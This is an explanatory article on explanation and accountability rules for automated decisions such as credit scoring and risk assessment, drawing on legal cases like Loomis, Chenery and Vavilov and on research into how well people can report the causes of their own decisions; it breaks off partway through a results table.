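# Explanation and accountability requirements for automated decisions, and where they slow the use of machine learning

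## What are explanation and accountability requirements?

Explanation and accountability requirements are rules that require an organisation to give reasons for its decisions about people and answer for the results. They may be statutes, professional codes, or conditions that a supervisor sets for the firms it oversees. They now cover automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines, such as refusing a loan, cancelling a benefit, or closing a driver's account on a platform. The organisation that uses such a system to decide about people is its deployer, whether or not it built the system. For example, if a bank buys a credit model from a software firm, the bank is the deployer.

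Legal definitions can be narrower. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, counts only decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and involve no meaningful human part. A decision still counts if an employee just signs off what the computer has settled, because that is not meaningful involvement. The definition excludes decisions that an employee genuinely weighs, even if the computer's score still largely determines them.

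### From data to decision

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes three steps in an automated decision. The deployer collects data about a person, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. In lending, the score usually estimates the chance that an applicant will default (fail to repay). *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) expresses the last step as an inequality, where the lender declines the applicant if f(x) > c. Here x is the applicant's credit record, c is the cut-off, and f(x) is the estimated log odds of default (the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment).

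Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose chance of default is at most 10 percent. The cut-off c is then ln(0.10/0.90), about −2.2. An applicant whose predicted chance of default is 20 percent scores ln(0.20/0.80), about −1.4, which is above the cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. This refusal is an adverse decision, as is a termination or an offer on worse terms. People at the bank chose the 10 percent limit, and changing it would change who gets loans even if the model stayed the same.

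The score traditionally comes from a table of points. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes such scores as rules that allocate points from a reference table and add them up. A clerk can check the sum by hand. An interpretable model is one that a person can follow in this way from input to output.

Many newer credit models instead use gradient-boosted trees, which *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) ranks among the best performers for the task. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a borrower's record that ends in a number. The training procedure chooses the questions automatically. It fits one tree to the records of past borrowers, then fits each new tree to the errors that remain, and the final score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. With five hundred trees of eight endpoints each, the score draws on up to four thousand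 numbers, and a single characteristic, such as the share of a credit limit in use, may appear in hundreds of trees in combination with different characteristics. This makes it hard to tell how much that characteristic contributes, or even whether more of it makes a client look riskier or safer.

The same factor can make some applicants riskier and others safer. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit data in which an older credit file raised or lowered an applicant's risk depending on how much credit the applicant was using. In a population like that, "a longer credit history helps you" is true of only some applicants. A correct statement needs conditions, and with enough interactions of this sort, the list of conditions approaches the length of the model itself. The model is an exact arithmetic rule, but it may not reduce to a much shorter rule that a person could state and apply to the next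 case. Deployers often provide a post-hoc explanation instead, which is an account of a complex model's output that a separate method produces afterwards.

### Four demands on one refused loan

One simulated applicant in the same study has a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and uses 53 percent of her revolving credit, the kind that credit cards provide. If a bank refuses her a loan, at least four parties may want an explanation, but they want different things from it.

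A person refused by an automated decision wants reasons that connect the refusal to her own record. "Your score was too low" is not enough, because it only restates the outcome.

If the bank allows loan officers to override the score, the officer needs to know when to trust it. The officer may know that the overdue debt was a disputed hospital bill, but a list of reasons for this one refusal hardly helps them tell whether the model has any information that distinguishes such a bill from an ordinary missed payment. The officer needs to know what kinds of cases the model handles badly.

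A banking supervisor wants evidence about how a model performs across all applicants, such as whether one in ten of the people it gives a 10 percent chance of default actually default, whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups, and whether it still works when economic conditions change. Model validation, an independent check that a model is sound and performs as intended, provides this kind of evidence.

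Finally, if the refusal was wrong, some party has to answer for it. A credit bureau may have supplied the data, a vendor trained the model, a bank committee set the cut-off and the officer sent the letter, so each can blame the others.

A deployer can meet any one of these demands and fail the rest. For example, a bank might send every refused applicant a clear letter about a model that nobody has validated, or keep extensive validation records and tell applicants nothing. Disputes about "explainable" systems go wrong when people treat meeting one demand as meeting another, as when a vendor offers a list of reasons as proof that the model is accurate.

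### Answering to a forum

The demand for a party who answers needs the most care, because people use "accountability" for almost anything they like about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He treats accountability as a relationship in which an identifiable actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning someone who can ask questions and pass judgement, and may face consequences as a result.

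Publishing information does not meet this definition, because no particular body has to scrutinise it. Nor does issuing a press release, since the organisation was free to say nothing. Bovens requires that sanctions be possible, even if nobody imposes them, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a disciplinary tribunal of fellow professionals or, more loosely, the press and the public. Bovens doubts that groups of clients and citizens always qualify, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction. The refused applicant also lacks that power. She can ask the bank for its reasons, but she needs a court, an ombudsman or a supervisor to judge the answer or sanction the bank.

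When the bureau, the vendor, the committee and the officer all contribute to a decision, it is hard to tell who is responsible for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One solution is to treat the organisation as the actor. A court can then hold the bank accountable for the outcome without working out which employee did what.

The theory was about public bodies, especially European ones, but writers on algorithms have adopted it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies it to the records that organisations keep about their systems, which support accountability only where they help someone give an account to a forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the view of the theory's proponents that transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but do not amount to it. On Bovens's definition, the bank also has to explain and justify its own conduct,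 including its choice to rely on a model that nobody can follow. A long record of good results might be part of its defence, but it is much harder to say whether such a record could ever be the whole defence.

### Justifying, explaining, contesting

"Explain and justify" refers to two tasks. A justification states why a decision is right under a rule or standard, while a causal explanation states what produced it. For the refused loan, the justification might be that the bank's lawful policy allows no loan above an estimated default chance of 10 percent, and this applicant's estimate is 20 percent. The causal explanation would identify what in her record raised the estimate. A valid justification may have played no part in the decision, as when an officer refuses an applicant out of dislike and then finds a policy that fits. Conversely, a complete trace of the model's arithmetic does not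 establish whether a bank should refuse anyone based on the result.

A causal explanation of a score depends on whom the applicant is compared with. When Sudjianto and Burakov compared their applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. They then compared her with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were closer to hers and who used, on average, 27 percent of their revolving credit. This time revolving credit contributed most, although her record and the model had not changed.

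What she can do next depends on which of the two reasons the bank gives her. If the reason is a missed payment, she cannot undo it, but she can dispute it, perhaps because the debt belonged to someone with a similar name. Challenging a past decision as wrong is called contestation. If the reason is her use of credit, she can pay down the balance and apply again. Learning what to change to get a different decision next time is called recourse. Neither reason establishes that a lower balance would be enough. To find out, the bank would have to run the altered record through the model and see which side of the cut-off it falls on.

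### Where the debate began

France's data protection law of January 1978 addresses automated judgement immediately after its opening general principle. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), is stricter with courts than with administrative and private decision-makers. A court decision that involves assessing human conduct may not be based on automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions, the law forbids such processing only as the *sole* basis. Rijo applies the word "solely" to the courts as well, which understates the original rule. The rule for courts survives in Article 47 of the amended law, according to *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022). The wider idea of limiting automated decisions passed through a 1995 European directive into Article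 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law.

The next article of the 1978 text gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when others use the results against them. That was reasonable to promise when programmers wrote out the reasoning line by line, but it is harder to keep when a model relies on four thousand numbers learned from past cases.

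An American criminal case made the debate prominent. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation.

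Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS score because Northpointe treated its weights as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence because he could verify the 21 questions and answers about his record and dispute the resulting scores, even if he could not see how the program calculated them. But the court restricted future use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how long a sentence should be, and may not treat them as decisive on whether someone can safely live under supervision. Reports must carry written warnings, including that Northpointe had withheld the weighting and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population. Judges must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. The French rule for administrators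 is similar in that a score may contribute to a decision but may not determine it.

The requirement to state other factors demands a justification for the sentence, but it doesn't establish whether COMPAS affected the sentence. The sentencing judge later said that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". That may be true, but nobody could test it. The appeal court was also poorly placed to assess COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", but it had already refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

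Evidence about the program's errors was easier to get. In May 2016, weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published a comparison of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with arrests in the two years after scoring. Among both black and white defendants, about 60 percent of those rated higher risk reoffended. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups and that unbiased scoring produces such a gap when the groups' score distributions differ. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge of bias. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) also called ProPublica's analysis flawed, but argued that the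 real problem was secrecy. Its partial reconstruction of COMPAS suggested that the program used age in a way that contradicted its stated method.

These critics and defenders needed only the scores and the later arrests to argue about error rates. The kind of evidence a regulator wants was therefore available even though Loomis could not learn how his own score was calculated. Northpointe kept the weights secret, but a court could have ordered it to disclose them. An applicant turned down by a boosted credit model faces a different problem, because the model has no short rule that a court could order disclosed.

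Three questions remain outside the courts, in lending, medicine, public administration, platform work and content moderation. The first is why people demand reasons from those who decide about them, when they mostly want the right decision. The second is where this demand slows the use of machine learning, as opposed to adding paperwork. The third concerns required reliability, the highest error rate at which people will still accept a system for use. Must a system that cannot give reasons for its decisions make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, and if so, how many fewer? *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* treats wrong answers in a fifth of cases as too many, even for a tool that only assists a decision.

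## Why are human officials expected to give reasons that follow rules?

A refusal can be correct without an explanation, so the demand for reasons needs a separate argument. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer made a well-known one in "Giving Reasons" (1995), which starts from the logical point that a reason is more general than the decision it supports.

Suppose a judge refuses to let a jury see a letter because it is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that its contents are true. The judge is deciding about one letter, but the reason counts equally against every other letter that is hearsay. Giving the reason therefore implies a rule, roughly "keep out hearsay unless something outweighs that", and invites other people to rely on it. Schauer concludes that people who give reasons commit themselves, at least provisionally, to deciding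 like cases alike, including cases they have not yet seen. An order given without a reason, such as "Close that door", carries no such commitment because it concerns only one door. Schauer's *Thinking like a Lawyer* (2009) has a section on how rules cover whole classes of cases.

### Two applicants to one fund

Suppose a town has a fund for emergency home repairs. Its regulations let officials refuse anyone who can reasonably afford the repair, and leave officials to decide what that means. Ana applies for £1,200 to replace a broken boiler. She has £3,400 in savings. The official refuses her and writes, "You have more than £3,000 in savings, so you can pay for the repair yourself."

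A week later Ben applies for the same amount with £3,900 in savings. The reason in Ana's letter applies to him too, so the official can either refuse him or find a relevant difference between the two cases. If Ben owes £2,500 of his savings in tax on Friday, the official can pay him and explain that money already owed to someone else does not count. That explanation is also general, so if Ana owed £2,000 to a funeral director when she applied, she can now ask for her case to be reopened. The official can also decide that £3,000 was the wrong limit, withdraw the reason and reconsider Ana's application. But the official cannot pay Ben, name no difference between them, and stand by the letter to Ana.

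If the official had written only "refused" in the first letter, paying Ben would not have contradicted any stated reason, and Ana could not have shown that the two decisions conflicted.

The official could try to avoid the commitment by giving a narrower reason. "You have £3,400, you live on Mill Lane and you applied on a Tuesday" may cover nobody except Ana, but the day she applied is irrelevant to whether she can afford a boiler. A reason as broad as "You have savings" would also bar a pensioner with £40 in the bank. A usable reason has to be broad enough to be relevant and narrow enough that the official would accept the same result in the other cases it covers. It is hard for a lender that uses a boosted credit model to give such a reason. A refusal letter that cites a short credit history implies that a short history counts against other people too, but in the data that Sudjianto and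 Burakov simulated, a longer history made some applicants riskier.

Schauer's argument allows for the objection that consistency is worth little if the first decision was wrong, because the commitment is provisional. If £3,000 is too low a limit, the official can take the reason back instead of wronging Ben too. But taking it back means admitting a mistake about Ana, which officials have some incentive to avoid. Giving reasons can therefore entrench a bad rule as well as a good one, unless someone outside the office can examine the rule.

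### How courts hold officials to their reasons

American courts refuse to consider better reasons that an agency thinks of after making a decision. In the leading case, managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred shares while steering it through a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would not let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company as other holders could. It said that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required it to refuse. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that they did not, and sent the case back to the Commission.

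The Commission then reached the same result with a new rationale, based on its own experience and the aims of the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in its second ruling, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1947), and restated that a court must judge an agency's action "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency". If those grounds are inadequate, the court may not uphold the action on a better ground that the agency didn't give.

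The managers still lost after four more years, so it is fair to ask what the delay achieved. Justice Robert Jackson objected in dissent that the Court had deferred to the Commission's experience with a problem the Commission had never faced before. The best defence of the rule is that Congress gave this choice to the Commission, and a court that supplied the missing ground would be making the choice itself. The rule is also specific to agencies. As *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out, the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court may affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reasons.

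Lawson and Postell (2023) cite a recent application of the rule, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020). The department had ended a programme that protected people who came to the United States illegally as children, and nine months later a new secretary offered fuller reasons in a second memorandum. The Court disregarded that memorandum as an after-the-fact defence, judged the decision by the reasons in the original one, and set the decision aside.

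After *Chenery* settled which reasons count, the Supreme Court addressed how good those reasons must be in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, then withdrew the order before it took effect. It reasoned that the order might save few lives because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all new cars with automatic belts that people could detach. The Court held that even if the agency was right about detachable belts, it had not explained why it dropped airbags too, or considered requiring airbags alone. A narrower majority also found that the agency had been too quick to dismiss the safety benefits of detachable belts. The Court required a rational connection between the facts an agency finds and the choice it makes, but a choice can meet that test even if the judges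 dislike it.

European Union law sets out the duty to give reasons in its founding texts. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons behind them, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons part of a right to good administration. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court of Justice held that an institution cannot repair a decision that lacked reasons by disclosing them once the person has sued, a rule similar to the one in *Chenery*. The court also accepts brief reasons for a decision that follows an established line, but requires a full account when a decision goes appreciably further than earlier ones.

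The fullest recent treatment is the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to a couple who, unknown to him, were posing as Canadians and working for Russian intelligence. After their arrest, the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for children of a foreign government's diplomats, representatives and employees. The Court upheld an order quashing her decision because she could not reasonably apply the exception to the child of people who had never held diplomatic privileges.

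The majority used the case to restate how courts should review officials' decisions. Judges should read an official's reasons with respect, should not expect perfection, and should not ask what they would have decided themselves. However, "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable." Where the law requires reasons, the official must also justify the decision to the person it affects. A court should not normally supply a missing justification, and internal records that the person never saw cannot supply it either.

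The judgment's position on consistency is close to Schauer's. Canadian administrative bodies do not have to follow their own earlier decisions the way courts follow precedent. But people are entitled to expect similar cases to get similar results, whichever official handles them, so a body that departs from a long-standing practice has to explain why. In the boiler example, the official may pay Ben, but must tell him and Ana what changed.

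Officials are also expected to justify a decision more fully when it affects someone more seriously. If it threatens a person's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the reasons must address those consequences. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* describes a later case about a woman whose visa expired before her immigration hearing. A tribunal ruled that the expiry ended her right to appeal a five-year ban from the country where her family lived. Two courts accepted that ruling as reasonable before the Supreme Court found the tribunal's justification inadequate.

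### What reasons do for the person

Besides encouraging consistency, reasons expose mistakes. If £2,000 of the money in Ana's account belongs to her sister, Ana can see from the letter about savings exactly what to correct. Writing reasons down may also help officials catch their own errors, since gaps in an argument are easier to see on paper. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada borrowed a judge's phrase for this, the "discipline of reasons". The idea is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, note that earlier studies had looked at whether giving reasons protects judges from cognitive biases, but none had tested whether it makes them less likely to depart from formal rules.

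Officials can also show respect by giving reasons. An official who says "because I say so" asks only for obedience, while one who gives a reason treats the other person as someone who can assess it and answer back. The Canadian judgment adds that people who get reasons are more likely to feel that officials treated them fairly. This is a weaker reason to require them, because a well-written letter could make an unfair decision feel fair.

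The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), gives a more practical argument. She starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, a group of abilities that let them look after themselves inside an institution by influencing its rules, adjusting their behaviour to meet them, and challenging mistakes or unfair treatment. These abilities matter most where some people hold power over others who cannot realistically leave, as with courts, welfare offices and, in her view, much of the economy. Punishing someone is hard to defend, for example, if they had no chance to learn the rule and obey it.

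Vredenburgh holds that an interest grounds a right only if it is weighty and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives do, and the burden is tolerable for everyone. The second condition is the most contestable, because evidence of unfair treatment might protect people well enough without any explanation. She answers with the case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him without explanation, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles it. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have known what this evidence meant, and would have needed to hear why the employers thought the test was relevant.

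The case also supports a different conclusion, because Behm had a lawyer in the family, which most applicants lack. Vredenburgh accepts much of this. She wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates, as caseworkers do for some welfare claimants, and she concedes that an explanation is useless without a way to appeal. To limit the burden, she asks institutions to state the relevant rules in general terms, with the main reasons for them, rather than give a full account of how a decision came about. In her view, an institution that distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to should not use a procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. For other benefits, she allows more abstract explanations.

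Critics doubt that this adds up to a general right. Karlan and Kugelberg's *No Right to an Explanation* (2025) argues that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) summarises a related complaint, that the right would demand more transparency than society expects from service industries, public policy or even good science. Mathilde Cohen, a legal scholar who studied immigration cases in France, concludes that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any particular benefit, because how far reasons empower people depends on what decision-makers think they are doing when they write them. For example, an official who sees the letter as protection against appeals will write it differently from one who wants Ana to understand it.

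### Decisions without reasons

Many human decisions are considered legitimate even though they come without reasons. An American jury in a criminal trial usually announces only "guilty" or "not guilty". A police officer who lets one speeding driver off with a warning owes the next driver no explanation. The Supreme Court of Canada had a practice of never explaining why it agreed to hear an appeal. Daly notes in *Unresolved Issues after Vavilov* that the court broke with this practice when it took the group of cases that included *Vavilov*.

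Some of this silence may be justified. *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons* (Cohen, 2009) questions whether a legal system must publish reasons to respect the rule of law. *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons* (Cohen, 2015) argues that giving reasons is important but often conflicts with efficiency, sincerity and guidance, which people also want from courts.

Giving reasons conflicts with efficiency. Martineau reports in *Restrictions on Publication and Citation of Judicial Opinions* that American appeal courts responded to rising caseloads by writing full opinions only in certain cases, such as those that make or change a rule, criticise existing law or resolve a conflict between authorities. Parties in other cases get a brief statement. Many courts also barred lawyers from citing these statements in later cases, an attempt to give a reason without accepting the commitment that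 Schauer describes.

Sincere reasons are harder to give when several people decide together. Three judges may agree that an appeal should fail but disagree about why, so a single text that all three can sign may contain reasons that some of them reject. A separate problem is that even one person's stated reasons may not be the true causes of a decision.

The conflict with guidance follows from Schauer's premise that a reason binds its author in future cases. An author who knows little about those cases should then hesitate to give one. On the fund's first day, the official may be sure that Ana can afford a boiler but not know whether £3,000 is the right limit for everyone. If the official simply refused, Ana would not learn why, but later applicants would be spared a badly chosen rule. This seems a good argument for waiting or for giving a modest reason, but it is a poor argument for never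 giving one, because after two hundred applications the official knows enough to set a limit.

Juries fit this picture fairly well, because jurors decide one case and disperse, so they have no second case to decide consistently with the first. The legal system relies on other safeguards, such as the judge's instructions on the law, the rules of evidence and the number of jurors who must agree. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that juries need not give reasons, as long as the accused can understand the verdict in some other way, for example from precise questions put to the jury. France, where jurors deliberate with professional judges, went further in 2011 and began to require written reasons. In the subtitle of a chapter on the French requirement, Cohen asks whether it safeguards defendants or guards the judges.

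The duty to give reasons is strongest when a public body uses legal power against an identified person. American federal agencies must briefly state their grounds for most denials of written applications. In Canada, the Supreme Court expects written reasons mainly when the person had a right to take part in the process, the decision would affect them seriously, or they can appeal. It doesn't expect reasons when a town council votes to pass a by-law, though judges can often find the rationale in the council's debate.

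Private organisations mostly don't have to give reasons for their decisions unless a statute requires it, and statutes cover some decisions but not others. Vredenburgh notes that British employers must give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks, and that American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. An American employer who rejects a job applicant generally owes no explanation, but discrimination law can require one if hiring results differ enough between groups. As a rule of thumb, federal enforcers look for a group whose hiring rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, and the employer may have to justify its method of selection.

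When an official had no duty to give reasons and none can be found in the record, Canadian judges still review the decision, but they focus on the outcome rather than the reasoning.

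## Are human decisions any more transparent than machine decisions?

Courts ask whether an official's stated reasons are good enough, but seldom whether those reasons actually led to the decision. American courts generally won't question officials about their private thinking. This matters because psychologists have found since the 1970s that people often can't accurately report what caused their decisions, at least when the cause is one they wouldn't think to look for.

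### What people get wrong about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

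People also cite causes that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it increased the scene's impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses much as an outsider would, by naming a plausible cause, which is correct when the real cause happens to be plausible.

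A third study is closer to a job interview. Students watched a college teacher with a European accent answer questions, either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less. But students who saw the warm version mostly liked the same accent, so the first group disliked the accent because they disliked him. An interviewer who made this mistake could sincerely give a rejected candidate a false reason.

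Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport causes in ordinary life. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tested the wrong thing, because what causes a decision process is different from the process itself. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings and liked the last pair best without knowing why the last pair had an advantage. This objection is a fair defence of introspection, but it wouldn't reassure an applicant whose file did badly because of its place in the pile.

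The stocking study also can't show which shoppers were influenced, since some would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by using a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, gave the participant the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

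Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Including swaps they reported noticing only afterwards raises the figure to at most 26 percent. In most of the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

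The effect, known as choice blindness, varies a lot with the task. Participants detected 40.5 percent of the swaps in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants detected 18.9 percent at the time and 60.9 percent at some point. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and found that they widened after swaps even when participants said nothing. This suggests that many people notice the swap but hesitate to say so. That makes people look less blind, but their explanations are no more accurate, because someone who notices the swap and still explains the swapped choice is giving a reason they know isn't theirs.

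People do better at reporting what they deliberately weighed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices between options with several features, such as flats that differ in rent and size. They estimated the weight each person gave each feature from the person's choices, then compared it with the weight the person reported. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across their studies, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Earlier research typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*.

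These results are compatible with the older ones. A loan officer may know fairly well how much weight she gave income relative to debts, but not realise that she also favoured applicants who reminded her of her brother. Her stated reasons would then leave out the factor a refused applicant would most want to challenge.

### Different officials, different answers

Even from an accurate reason, an applicant learns little about what another official in the same office would have decided. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a test of how much such judgments differ. Executives at a large insurance company wrote realistic cases, and the company's underwriters, who set premiums, each priced them independently. Kahneman and his colleagues then compared pairs of underwriters, expressing the difference between their prices as a percentage of the average of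 the two.

Executives at an insurance company expected underwriters' prices for the same customer to differ by about 10 percent, but the median difference was 55 percent, the gap between a premium of $9,500 and one of $16,700. The employees who estimate the cost of claims differed by a median of 43 percent. Nobody at the company had noticed, probably because each customer normally gets a price from only one underwriter.

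The stakes are higher in asylum cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. Across the country, female judges granted asylum at a rate 44 percent higher than male judges did.

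Unlike the underwriters, the asylum judges were not deciding identical cases. One judge may have seen more applicants without lawyers, for example, and such applicants win much less often. But such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 83 percentage points between judges who hear applicants from the same country in the same courthouse. The data can't show which judge applied the law more accurately.

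These judges have to give reasons, so that duty evidently doesn't make a group of officials consistent. Schauer argues that giving a reason commits a person to deciding like cases alike, but it doesn't commit that person's colleagues, which helps explain the inconsistency. The two Miami judges could each have followed their own reasons for years and still disagreed. An appeal court can impose a common rule only on the cases that reach it, and much of the disagreement may be about whether to believe the applicant, which appeal courts are reluctant to revisit.

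A fixed credit model has the advantage of giving identical scores to applicants with identical records. But it also repeats any mistake for every applicant whose record triggers it, while an underwriter's mistakes affect only her own customers.

### Does having to explain a decision improve it?

People might still decide more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that this depends heavily on who asks, when, and about what. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how the decision-maker reached the decision than in how it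 turned out.

Few offices meet all of these conditions. According to the review, people who know what their audience wants tend to shift towards it. If the official who refused Ana's boiler application knows that her manager wants to spend less, having to explain herself to this manager may make her stricter without making her more careful. If she learns only after refusing Ana that she must give reasons, she is likely to look for arguments to defend the refusal. Accountability can also make some errors worse. In some experiments, people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account.

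Most of this evidence comes from the laboratory. John Zhuang Liu's *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018) is one of the few experiments with working judges, and it was conducted in China. But judges in an experiment don't write for an appeal court or a losing party, and Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that the reader matters at least as much as the act of writing.

### Are machines held to an unfair standard?

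If human reasons are this unreliable, it may be unfair to demand more from a machine. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues make the best-known case for this view in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but argue that many proposals would require the wrong kind.

Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three levels of explanation for behaviour. The physical level concerns matter and forces, the design level concerns how the parts of a system work together, and the intentional level concerns beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her evening, and an account of her neurons would not help her friends understand it. Zerilli and colleagues point out that nobody has required human decision-makers to explain themselves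 at the design level. A judge can say how much weight she gave to a defendant's age without anyone knowing how her brain arrived at that weight. They conclude that automated decisions need the same sort of explanation, such as which factors counted and how much.

Critics worry that a stricter standard would keep useful systems out of the areas that need them most. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords wrote that it was unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, a test that human doctors and loan officers have never had to meet. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of learned calculations. It also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as medicine and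 finance, even if those systems were less accurate.

Zerilli and colleagues think the required level of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. But they accept that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Zerilli and colleagues are less convincing on one objection, that algorithms need closer scrutiny because an algorithm can't lose its job or go to prison for a bad decision, as a person can. They reply that punishment exists to counteract bad motives, which machines don't have. But a lender that profits from a model has a motive to overlook its faults, and so does the company that sold it.

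### Why a judge seems easier to understand

Zerilli and colleagues suspected that people demand more of machines because they overestimate how transparent humans are. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. About 400 online participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending. Half gave their rating straight away. The other half first had to explain the process in detail, which usually makes people realise how little they know. Two more experiments of similar size covered recruiters who assess video interviews and radiologists who read scans.

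| Decision-maker | Rating given straight away | Rating given after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
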